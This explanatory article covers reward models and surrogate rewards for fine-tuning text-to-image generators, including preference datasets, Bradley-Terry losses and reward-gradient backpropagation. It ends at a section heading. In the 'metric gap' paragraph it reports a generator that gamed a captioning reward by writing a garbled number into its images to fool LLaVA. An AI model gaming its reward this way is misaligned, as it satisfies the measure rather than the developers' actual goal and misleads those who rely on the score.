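# Learned reward models as stand-ins for a target metric in fine-tuning image generators

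## What is an image generator being trained to do when it is fine-tuned on a reward?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images to produce the sort of picture that usually accompanies a given caption. After this stage, called pre-training, a generator can fit its training images well and still miss details of a prompt. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) attributes two common faults, wrong object counts and wrong colours, to pre-training.

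Reward fine-tuning is a second, much shorter training stage that aims directly at a chosen quality. A reward is a function that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number, and training changes the generator's weights, written θ, so that its images score higher. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses file size as a simple example. Captions rarely mention file size, so users cannot request a small file through the prompt, but a reward can measure it. Some rewards have a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score, but many useful rewards do not. For those, developers can train another network, a surrogate reward, to imitate the score, and follow the surrogate's gradient instead.

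### From noise to image

In pre-training a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images and train a network to estimate what lies underneath. Sampling, the making of a new image, starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. Flow-matching models describe the same process as motion. Time t runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (finished image), and the network outputs a velocity v for the noisy image at that moment. The simplest update, which McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, use as their starting point, moves the image from time t to a slightly earlier time s:

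xₛ = xₜ + (s − t) · v(xₜ, t, c; θ)

Here xₜ is the noisy image at time t and c is the prompt. The velocity points towards the average of all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy one. At the start, almost any picture that fits the prompt could have, so one long step would produce a blur. Short steps settle the layout first and the detail later. Black and colleagues sampled with 50 steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, kept the default of 40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available flow-matching model. The update above is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, whereas the usual diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, which matters for one of the two families of training method.

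Stable Diffusion and related models denoise a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that represents the image, rather than the pixels themselves. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the finished grid into pixels. *HERO* (2024), a method for fine-tuning on human feedback, describes the same two stages. A reward that takes an image as input can therefore be computed only after the decoder has run.

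Forty passes through a large network are slow. A few-step generator produces an image in about one to four passes. Developers usually make one by distillation, training a student network to reach in one step a result that takes the original many. In a latent consistency model, for example, the student learns to map any point on the original's path directly to the path's end. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with two-step versions of such models. The generator makes a rough image, the sampler adds noise to it, and a second pass cleans it up. For a fixed prompt and starting noise, the noise added between the two passes is the only source of variation.

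Fine-tuning can change all of a generator's weights or train only a small addition to them. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Black and colleagues found in one comparison that LoRA needed a higher learning rate to match full fine-tuning.

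### The objective

In its simplest form the objective is the average reward of the generator's own images:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ]

The average runs over a set of training prompts c and over images x sampled from the generator. Taken literally, this objective is at its maximum when the generator produces nothing but top-scoring images for each prompt, even if that means the same image every time. Nothing in the formula asks for variety, or for any quality that r does not measure. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the original model:

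J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ] − β · KL( p ‖ q )

In this formula p is the distribution of images from the fine-tuned generator, q is the distribution from the original one, and β sets the price of moving away. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over images drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the fine-tuned generator favours images that the original would rarely have made. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, give the distribution that maximises this objective:

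p*(x | c) = q(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z(c)

Z(c) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The result follows because the penalised objective for a prompt equals −β · KL(p ‖ p*) plus a constant, which is largest when p = p*.

So the ideal fine-tuned generator is the original one with its images reweighted by reward. Suppose two images are equally likely at first and score 1.0 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the better image becomes about 7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.02, about 22,000 times. An image that the original generator could never produce stays impossible at any β. Real training only approaches this distribution, and the penalty takes several forms. Liu and colleagues compute it step by step from the squared difference between the two models' velocities. In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune few-step generators and compare whole distributions of noisy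 images instead. They argue that keeping every point of every path close to the original is needlessly strict. Black and colleagues used no penalty and instead took the last saved version of the generator before its images began to deteriorate.

### Rewards with and without a gradient

The best-known rewards with a gradient are neural networks that score images the way people do. Several build on CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into one vector space, placing images near texts that describe them.

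- ImageReward, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, combines features of the image and the prompt and outputs a single number. Its data consist of about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.
- PickScore, from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, multiplies a CLIP vector for the prompt with a CLIP vector for the image. Its data come from people who used a web application to make pictures for themselves.
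- HPSv2, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on a dataset of 798,090 human choices.
- The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear function of CLIP's image vector, fitted to 176,000 human ratings.

Each of these computes its score through smooth operations, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. The same is true of newer models with larger backbones, such as HPSv3 (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which is built on a vision-language model and trained on 1.17 million comparisons.

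Text recognition breaks the chain of derivatives from the reward back to the image. When a prompt asks for a sign with certain words, Liu and colleagues read the text in the image and count the edits needed to turn it into the requested text. The reward is one minus the number of edits divided by the number of characters requested, with a floor of zero. If the prompt asks for HELLO and the sign reads HELO, the reward is 0.8. A slight change to a pixel almost always leaves the recognised letters the same, so the derivative is zero, and when a letter does change, the reward jumps. Object counting has the same problem. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75, no matter how closely another part of the image resembles a giraffe.

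Black and colleagues also built a reward from captions. A vision-language model, LLaVA, describes the generated image, and a second program measures how closely the description matches the prompt. Both parts contain neural networks, but the description passed between them is made of discrete words, so gradients can't flow directly from the reward back to the image. Live human choice is the extreme case, since a person choosing between two images supplies one bit and no derivative.

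### Two families of method

Reward-gradient methods treat the generator, the decoder and the reward as one differentiable function, so they need a reward that has a gradient. They can compute from a single image how each weight should change to raise the score. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, stops sampling at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there, and backpropagates the score's gradient through that step to the weights.

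Policy-gradient methods need only the reward's value. They come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that turn out well. Black and colleagues named their version DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimisation. Each denoising step counts as an action, and the reward arrives once, for the finished image x₀. Because the diffusion sampler adds random noise at every step, each step has a known probability, and the gradient of the average reward becomes

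∇J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ ∇ log p(xₛ | xₜ, c; θ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps that led to the image. The derivative falls on the generator's own probabilities and never on r. The update makes the steps behind high-scoring images more likely, so a letter count or a file size serves as well as a neural network. To get several updates out of one batch of images, Black and colleagues weight each term by the ratio between the step's probability under the new weights and under the old. *OP-GRPO* (2026) relies on the same kind of correction for training on images that the current generator did not produce.

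Flow-matching models generate images in deterministic steps, which have no probabilities for training to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues' method, Flow-GRPO, therefore adds noise to each step, with a correction that leaves the distribution of images at every time unchanged. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and Flow-GRPO replaces each image's reward with how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's mean. Four images of a sign that score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 receive 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Flow-GRPO raised the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 59% to 92%.

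Policy gradient updates are noisy because the reward scores the whole image, without showing which part of it, or which random nudge during sampling, deserves the credit. McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of the individual updates to the flow may work against the reward, with progress coming only from the average. Few-step generators have a further problem. Jia and colleagues point out that the second step of a two-step model is deterministic and has no probability to adjust, so the gradient covers only the first half of the sampling process. This is one reason surrogate rewards have attracted the most interest for fast generators.

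### From human judgement to surrogate reward

Developers often fine-tune for vague goals, such as more beautiful pictures, better composition or more expressive lighting. McAllister and colleagues call this the "true reward" and note that nobody can write it as a loss function. Developers instead choose a target metric that they can compute or collect, such as text accuracy or a person's pick between two images. If the target metric has no usable gradient, they may add a surrogate reward, a differentiable model trained on pairs of images ranked by the target metric to give the higher-ranked image a higher score. The target metric can fail to match the developers' judgement, and the surrogate can independently fail to match the target metric.

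The surrogate gap is the disagreement between the surrogate reward and the target metric. PickScore is a measured example if the target metric is the users' own choices. On prompts that Kirstain and colleagues held out from training, PickScore predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Some of the error is due to the difficulty of the task. Human experts reached only 68.0% because they did not know what the user had in mind.

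The metric gap is the disagreement between the target metric and what people want from the images. Black and colleagues encountered this gap when they trained on their captioning reward with prompts that asked for a number of animals. They used no surrogate, so there was no surrogate gap. The generator nevertheless learned to write something like the requested number into the picture, in one case "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing misled LLaVA, and the score went up. A surrogate that imitated this metric perfectly would have rewarded the same images.

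A disagreement can belong to either gap, depending on the reward model's role in the experiment. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward as a surrogate for human judgement. Jia and colleagues made it the target metric, treating it as a black box, ignoring its gradient, and training a second network in latent space to imitate its rankings.

| Experiment | Target metric | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|
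| Xu and colleagues | Annotators' rankings | ImageReward |
| Jia and colleagues | ImageReward; in further runs, yes-or-no questions about the image, or caption similarity | A network that scores latents |
| Luo and colleagues | Scores without a gradient, such as object counts and text accuracy | A diffusion model trained on ranked groups of images |
| Liu and colleagues | Text accuracy, object counts and positions, or PickScore | None (policy gradient) |

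On held-out pairs, ImageReward agreed with the annotators 65.14% of the time. The disagreement on the remaining third is surrogate gap in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but metric gap in Jia and colleagues', where improving the second network cannot reduce it. Human judgments also vary, and Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on only 65.3% of pairs. Wu and colleagues found that agreement depends on how different the images are. It reached 93.1% when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and fell to 65.2% between two versions of Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning mostly compares images from a single generator, so it is probably one of the harder cases.

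## How can ranked pairs of images teach a model to imitate a metric?

A surrogate reward R is trained on preference pairs, which record which of two images won but not a score for either. The usual way to learn scores from such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It turns two scores into a predicted probability that one image beats the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded outcomes.

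### The Bradley-Terry loss

The model gives each image a positive strength, exp(R). An image's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength:

P(winner beats loser) = exp(R(winner)) / [ exp(R(winner)) + exp(R(loser)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(winner)) leaves σ(R(winner) − R(loser)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same. Training looks for weights ψ that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The probabilities of separate pairs multiply, and the negative logarithm turns their product into a sum, to which each pair contributes

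L(ψ) = −log σ( R(winner) − R(loser) )

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.2, the difference is 1.0, so the predicted win probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the formula uses only the difference.

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability that R assigned to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair and 0.73 for the reversed one, so pairs that R orders wrongly produce larger updates.

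PickScore uses a version that also allows for ties. Kirstain and colleagues represent the user's choice as a pair of probabilities, (1, 0) for a clear winner and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie, and minimise the KL divergence between these and the model's prediction. This is the loss above when there is a clear winner, and for a tie it is lowest when the two scores are equal. The Thurstone model is similar, but it replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve and treats each judgement as a true score plus random error. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* for a reward model that scores noisy images, because they can increase the assumed error as the noise increases.

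### What the labels leave out

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of R's scores for one prompt doesn't change it. An image that scores 3 for one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an image that scores 2 for another. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that developers often train reward models on pairs and then use them to score single images. The constant does little harm in fine-tuning, because its derivative with respect to the image is zero and the normalising term Z(c) cancels it in the formula for the ideal fine-tuned generator. It does matter if a developer sets one quality threshold for all prompts.

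The size of a win matters more, and the label doesn't record it. If the target metric is text accuracy, a win of 0.90 over 0.50 gets the same label as a win of 0.90 over 0.89. When people supply the labels, their disagreement restores some of this information. If 90 of 100 people prefer the first image, the loss is lowest when the model scores it log(90/10), or about 2.2, above the second. If only 55 prefer it, the best difference is about 0.2.

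A deterministic metric ranks a given pair of images the same way every time, whether the margin is 0.40 or 0.01, so a larger difference between the model's scores for the two images, in the metric's order, always lowers the loss. Increasing the difference in the earlier example from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, and increasing it to 5 lowers the loss to 0.007. The loss approaches zero only as the difference goes to infinity.

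The surrogate's mistakes partly limit its scale, because stretching the scores increases the loss on wrongly ordered pairs. If R orders 90% of its training pairs correctly, with the same gap in every pair, the gap that minimises the loss is 2.2. At 99% it is 4.6. The scale then reflects how often R errs rather than anything about the metric. A large network that orders every training pair correctly has no such limit, so its scale depends on regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and on when training stops.

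This changes the effect of the KL penalty, because its weight β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. At β = 0.1, if two images are equally likely before fine-tuning and their rewards differ by 0.2, fine-tuning makes the better one about 7 times as likely as the other. Stretching the gap to 0.4 makes it about 55 times as likely.

Ranked pairs also don't determine how far apart the scores should be. Suppose three images have text accuracies of 0.50, 0.89 and 0.90, and R scores them 0, 1 and 2, which puts every pair in the right order. A generator that always reaches 0.89 and one that alternates between 0.50 and 0.90 both have an average surrogate reward of 1, but their average text accuracies are 0.89 and 0.70. Fine-tuning raises the average reward, so even a perfect ranking of single images does not guarantee that it favours the better generator. A real network will probably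 do better, because it can hardly tell the images at 0.89 and 0.90 apart, and its mistakes on such close pairs keep the gap between their scores small.

### Pairs from people

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, an open collection of prompts by real users. Annotators rated the images for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. A ranking of nine images yields 36 pairs, which saves annotators time, but the pairs overlap heavily. The work took two months and covered 8,878 prompts. Their model, ImageReward, overfitted quickly, so they had to freeze part of the network. Increasing the training set from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised its accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

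PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset collected through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The choices are authentic, but some prompts are heavily repeated. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues compensate by giving less weight to examples with more frequent prompts.

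For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 people to rank images and used ChatGPT to remove artists' names and other style words from the prompts. Each training group of four images received a ranking from one annotator, while each test group received rankings from ten. HPSv2 matched 83.3% of the test choices. Two annotators agreed with each other on 78.1%, and a single annotator agreed with the average ranking on 85.0%. A model can predict choices better than one person can because it learns from many people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out.

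Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair they commissioned for HPSv3, and trained on the pairs with over 95% confidence in the label. This filter removes labeling errors, but it also removes closely matched pairs, whose split votes would have shown how small the difference was. Their network outputs a mean and a spread for each score, so uncertain scores lead to less confident predictions. This design raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs and from 76.3% to 76.9% on their own.

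Preference datasets have kept growing. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry model trained on about 5 million Arena Leaderboard votes on images from more than 100 generators. Its developers slightly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images so that the model would depend less on these surface features. They still treat its score as a measure of general appeal and use separate rewards to check whether an image follows its prompt.

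A person's choice between two images mixes taste with faithfulness to the prompt, and the label does not show which one decided it. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) rescored the pairs in Pick-a-Pic with separate measures of beauty and of match with the prompt. Nearly half of the winners had a lower LAION aesthetic score than the losers, and about 40% matched the prompt less well by CLIP's score. The paper therefore kept only the 168,539 of 511,840 pairs in which the winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser and was not much less beautiful. A stricter filter, which required the winner to be at least as good on every measure, produced a reward model that tracked beauty and gave too little weight to the prompt.

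Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, isolated the second ingredient by holding the image fixed and checking whether a reward model scored the correct description higher than a false one. On a test of object positions, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were right 50% to 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On one of two counting tests, they were right 53% to 56% of the time. HPSv3 reached 86% on positions and 63% on that counting test, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with no preference training, reached 97% and 71%.

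Su and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes abilities the network already had. They treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, whereas Ma and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the difference may come from using a different base model. But Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on ImageReward's pairs, and its visual understanding declined too. Neither LoRA nor averaging the old and new weights prevented the decline without reducing accuracy on preferences.

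Different training data helped. In an ordinary pair, the two images share a prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the loss, while differences in style or sharpness remain. Su and colleagues added pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt. Anything that depends only on the image then cancels, so R can lower the loss on these pairs only by judging how well the image matches the prompt. They mixed 37,444 such pairs, converted from existing question-answering datasets, with 119,765 ordinary ones. The resulting model still predicted human choices with 66.3% accuracy, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, and was much better at understanding images. The added pairs also link the scores for different prompts, which removes much of R's freedom to add a constant for each prompt.

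### Pairs from a metric, or the metric's value?

When the labels come from a target metric, most of these difficulties disappear. The metric can label as many images as the developers can generate, including images from the generator they are fine-tuning. It labels the same images the same way every time, and a text-recognition score does not depend on how attractive the image is. However, any fault in the metric passes into the labels.

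Developers can also choose which images to compare. Jia and colleagues pair the best image in a batch with the worst, and Luo and colleagues extend the loss from pairs to groups. Coarse metrics limit this choice because they produce ties. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, several images may show three and all score 0.75, so no pair of those images has a winner.

Developers sometimes know which image should win without measuring anything. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) pairs an image generated from the correct prompt, which is labeled the winner, with one generated from an altered prompt. The accuracy of these labels depends on how well the generator follows its prompts, and people checked all 365 pairs in the test set.

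People find it easier to choose between two images than to give one a score such as 0.83. A metric already computes a score for each image, and converting those scores into ranked pairs discards their values. Regression instead trains R to output the metric's value by minimising the squared error (R(x, c) − r(x, c))². In principle, this determines the constant, the scale and the spacing.

Regression also has a weakness, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose images score around 0.9 for an easy prompt and around 0.2 for a hard one, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 within each prompt. A network that ignores the image and outputs the prompt's average explains 98% of the variance, but it cannot distinguish good images from bad ones for the same prompt, which is the only distinction that fine-tuning can use. Predicting a prompt's difficulty does not lower the Bradley-Terry loss, because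 the loss depends on the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, and the difficulty cancels. Subtracting each prompt's average from the metric before regression has a similar effect, provided there are several scored images per prompt.

Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a regression loss and a ranking loss on the same data in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*. They trained their reward model, DeFlowCritic, on about 5,000 images, each with one correct prompt and four to seven altered ones. Rules assign every prompt a value. For an image of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the correct prompt gets 1, a prompt with one wrong colour gets 0.75, one with both colours wrong gets 0.5, and one with both objects wrong gets 0. The regression loss is a cross-entropy that is lowest when R outputs this value. The ranking loss resembles the Bradley-Terry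 loss, but weights each pair by the difference between its two values.

On 240 test images, the model trained by regression alone scored the correct prompt above all the altered ones for 226 images, and the model trained by ranking alone did so for 224. Both correctly ordered about 99% of pairs with different values. A third model, trained to separate correct prompts from altered ones without grades, found the correct prompt just as often but correctly ordered only 74% of the pairs. Training on graded values therefore improved the ordering with either loss. Khan and colleagues use both losses in the final model.

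Regression is therefore the natural choice when the size of a difference in the metric is meaningful and values are comparable between prompts, as with the share of correct letters. Pairs are preferable when the labels come from people, or when the metric's ranking is more reliable than its values, as may be true of a vision-language model asked to rate images from 1 to 10. DeFlowCritic weights pairs by the size of the win, a compromise that needs the metric's values but does not force R to reproduce them.

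### Which network should read the image?

Developers usually start with a network that already relates images to text, add a small output layer and fine-tune it on the pairs. PickScore and HPSv2 build on CLIP, which encodes the image and the prompt separately, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, whose layers combine the two before the output layer scores them. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on the same data, BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy and CLIP 63.0%. Model size made a larger difference on Ma and colleagues' test set, where CLIP reached 63.5%, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters 66.3%, and one with 7 billion 76.9%.

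All of these networks take pixels as input, so to use their gradients, developers have to decode every image and backpropagate through the decoder. A diffusion model already takes latents as input, and it has learned in pre-training to relate them to text at every noise level. A reward model built on one can therefore skip the decoder and score an image before it is finished.

The 2025 latent reward model, LRM, was an early version of this idea. It takes the denoising network and text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, adds random amounts of noise to both images in a pair, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the noisy latents. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did the same with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.4 million pairs. On Ma and colleagues' test pairs, its model was right 74.0% of the time on clean images, 73.0% at t = 0.5, and 65.1% at t = 0.75, where little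 of the picture is visible. The model relied heavily on pre-training. With random starting weights and smaller images, the same network reached 63.0% after three passes through the data, against 71.9% after one pass from the pre-trained weights.

DiNa-LRM, which Liu, Yang and colleagues trained with the Thurstone loss, has the same backbone. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on human choices from four datasets. The figures for LRM and DiNa-LRM come from Liu, Yang and colleagues, those for DRM from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Ma and colleagues.

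| Reward model | Backbone | Input | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | CLIP | Pixels | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Pixels | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | Pixels | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | Pixels | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7B | Pixels | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
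| LRM | SDXL | Latents | 60.4 | – | 71.2 | 53.8 |
| DRM | SD 3.5 Medium | Latents | 64.1 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 74.0 |
| DiNa-LRM | SD 3.5 Medium | Latents | 60.3 | – | 82.1 | 75.0 |

Accuracy varies more between test sets than between many of the models. PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost 7 points on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it on HPD v2, so an accuracy figure means little without the source of the pairs. The best latent models come close to HPSv3 with about a third of its parameters, and on HPD v3, DRM scores 74.0% against 66.3% for the 2-billion-parameter version of HPSv3. Latent models also use less memory during fine-tuning. In one step on a 1,024 by 1,024 image, DiNa-LRM needed 51% less peak memory than HPSv3.

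DeFlowCritic's accuracies are much higher, but its task is easier because the altered prompts contain definite errors. DeFlowCritic picked the correct prompt for 97% of images at t = 0.465 and for 91% at t = 0.78. Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision-language model on the same data, but it had to work from decoded noisy images, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 67%. This is strong evidence for using diffusion backbones on unfinished images, but weaker evidence for using them on finished ones, which vision-language models normally process.

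A latent reward model works only with generators that share its latent space. The LRM built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also improved Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same encoder. Its score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, rose from 48.6 to 56.0. The score of SDXL, which uses a different encoder, fell from 49.4 to 40.9. Liu, Yang and colleagues note that latents may also hide small pixel-level flaws, which fine-tuning could amplify.

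Newer benchmarks mostly compare judges that write out text before giving a verdict. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 text-to-image pairs, and *RubricRM* (2026) uses it to compare its own reward model with general models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, which reasons in words before it scores, beats every open reward model that outputs only a number, and approaches GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Writing out text generally makes it impractical to pass a gradient from the verdict back to the image, but developers can still use such a judge as the target metric and train a differentiable surrogate on its rankings of images.

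## How does the reward's gradient reach the generator's weights?

A reward model's gradient is with respect to the pixels of a finished image, but fine-tuning needs the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. Backpropagation computes it by working backward from the reward model through the decoder and then through the sampling steps, from last to first. The procedure is the same for a preference model such as HPSv2 and for a surrogate trained on a metric's rankings. Sampling is the hard part because an image may take 50 runs of a large network. Most methods backpropagate through only a few of those runs, and they differ in which ones they choose.

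### From the score to the first sampling step

The first stage gives the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Many reward models take small images, so the gradient must also pass through the resizing step. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, shrank images from 512 by 512 pixels to 224 by 224 before scoring them. With 1,024 by 1,024 images, they also shifted each image randomly by a few pixels, which varied the positions sampled for the smaller copy.

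The gradient then passes through the decoder, whose weights usually stay fixed, to the finished latent, x₀. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from training the decoder or the text encoder in early experiments, so it trained only the denoising network. If the reward model scores latents directly, the gradient doesn't pass through the decoder.

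The sampling steps come last. If a step has size h, it turns the noisy latent xₜ into xₛ = xₜ − h · v(xₜ). The weights θ affect xₛ in two ways. They determine the velocity at this step, and they also determined xₜ, because every earlier step used the same network. The chain rule adds the two effects:

∂xₛ/∂θ = −h · ∂v(xₜ)/∂θ + (I − h · ∂v(xₜ)/∂x) · ∂xₜ/∂θ

The first term is the step's own contribution. The second is the combined contribution of all earlier steps, multiplied by a matrix. This matrix contains the Jacobian ∂v/∂x, which describes how each number in the velocity changes with each number in the noisy latent. I is the identity matrix.

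Backpropagation never writes the matrix out. It starts with g, the gradient of the score with respect to x₀. At each step it multiplies g by −h · ∂v/∂θ to get that step's share of the weight gradient, and by I − h · ∂v/∂x to get the g for the step before. The shares of all the steps add up to the full gradient, and training moves the weights in that direction:

θ ← θ + η · ∂R/∂θ

where η is the learning rate. The algorithm that Clark and colleagues printed has a minus sign here, which would lower the score. Their text describes gradient ascent, so the plus sign is the intended one. Wu and colleagues printed the same minus sign. Other papers define the loss as the negative reward and subtract its gradient, which gives the same update as the plus sign.

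Multiplying R by a constant multiplies the whole gradient by the same constant, so the arbitrary scale of a reward model trained on ranked pairs also matters here. Clark and colleagues combined three rewards and, because the gradients differed so much in size, settled on weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the LAION aesthetic score.

Classifier-free guidance, a common way of making images follow their prompts more closely, complicates the gradient. The sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then extrapolates from the unprompted output past the prompted one. Both runs depend on θ, so an exact gradient passes through both. Some developers treat the run without the prompt as a constant to save computation. ReFL originally left guidance out of training, and Clark and colleagues found that adding it made little difference.

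### A two-step example

Suppose an image is a single number x, the generator has a single weight θ, and the velocity is θx. Sampling starts at x = 1 and takes two steps of size 0.5. With θ = 0.2, the first step gives 1 − 0.5 · 0.2 · 1 = 0.90, and the second gives 0.90 − 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.90 = 0.81.

As a function of the weight, the output is (1 − 0.5θ)², and its derivative at θ = 0.2 is −0.90. If the reward increases as x gets smaller, training should therefore raise θ. The derivative has three parts:

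- The second step's own contribution is −0.5 · 0.90 = −0.45.
- The first step's own contribution is −0.5 · 1 = −0.50.
- The cross-step term is (−0.5 · 0.2) · (−0.50) = +0.05. It arises because a change in the first step's output also changes the velocity at the second step.

Backpropagating through only the last step gives −0.45. Backpropagating through both steps but treating the network's input as a constant each time gives −0.95, because this leaves out the +0.05. Treating a value as a constant is called detaching it, or stopping the gradient.

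All these results have the same sign, so each would move θ in the right direction. In a real generator with millions of weights, leaving out terms can change the direction of the update as well as its size.

Shorter steps do not make the cross-step terms disappear, because each term is much smaller but there are far more of them. If the sampler takes 50 steps of size 0.02 instead of two steps, the full derivative is −0.82 and the version with detached inputs is −0.91. The last step alone now contributes only −0.016.

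### Memory and exploding gradients

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer, called activations, to compute a network's derivatives. Normal sampling discards them as it goes. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues estimated that training Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 gigabytes of memory for a single run of the network, so a chain of 50 runs would take about a terabyte. Training a LoRA with 800,000 weights instead of the full 800 million roughly halved the memory needed.

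Gradient checkpointing reduced memory use to 15 gigabytes. The sampler stores only the noisy latent at the start of each step. During the backward pass, it reruns the network for one step, uses the activations, and discards them before moving to the previous step. Memory use then depends mainly on the size of one step, but the network has to run twice for each step. A two-step generator has only two runs to store, so memory is a much smaller problem for the fast generators that surrogate rewards are often used to train.

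Checkpointing doesn't change the gradient, so the second obstacle remains. The gradient for an early step contains one matrix I − h · ∂v/∂x for every step that follows. If each of 49 matrices stretched the gradient by a factor of 1.2, their product would stretch it by a factor of about 7,600, while a factor of 0.8 each would shrink it to about 0.00002 of its size. Real matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, so a long product can leave a very large gradient that points mainly along the few directions the product stretches most.

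Clark and colleagues measured how the gradient changes when it is backpropagated through the last K of 50 steps. The gradient grew larger as K increased, and for K above 30 it was almost at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone. Backpropagating through more steps therefore changed the gradient's direction as well as its size. This doesn't show which gradient is better, since early steps could legitimately require different changes.

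The usual remedy is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a limit. With K = 50, a limit of 0.001 improved training substantially, while a limit of 1,000 hindered it. With K = 1, the limit made almost no difference. Clipping did not close the gap between long and short chains, probably because it changes only the gradient's length, not its direction.

### Training the last steps: ReFL and DRaFT

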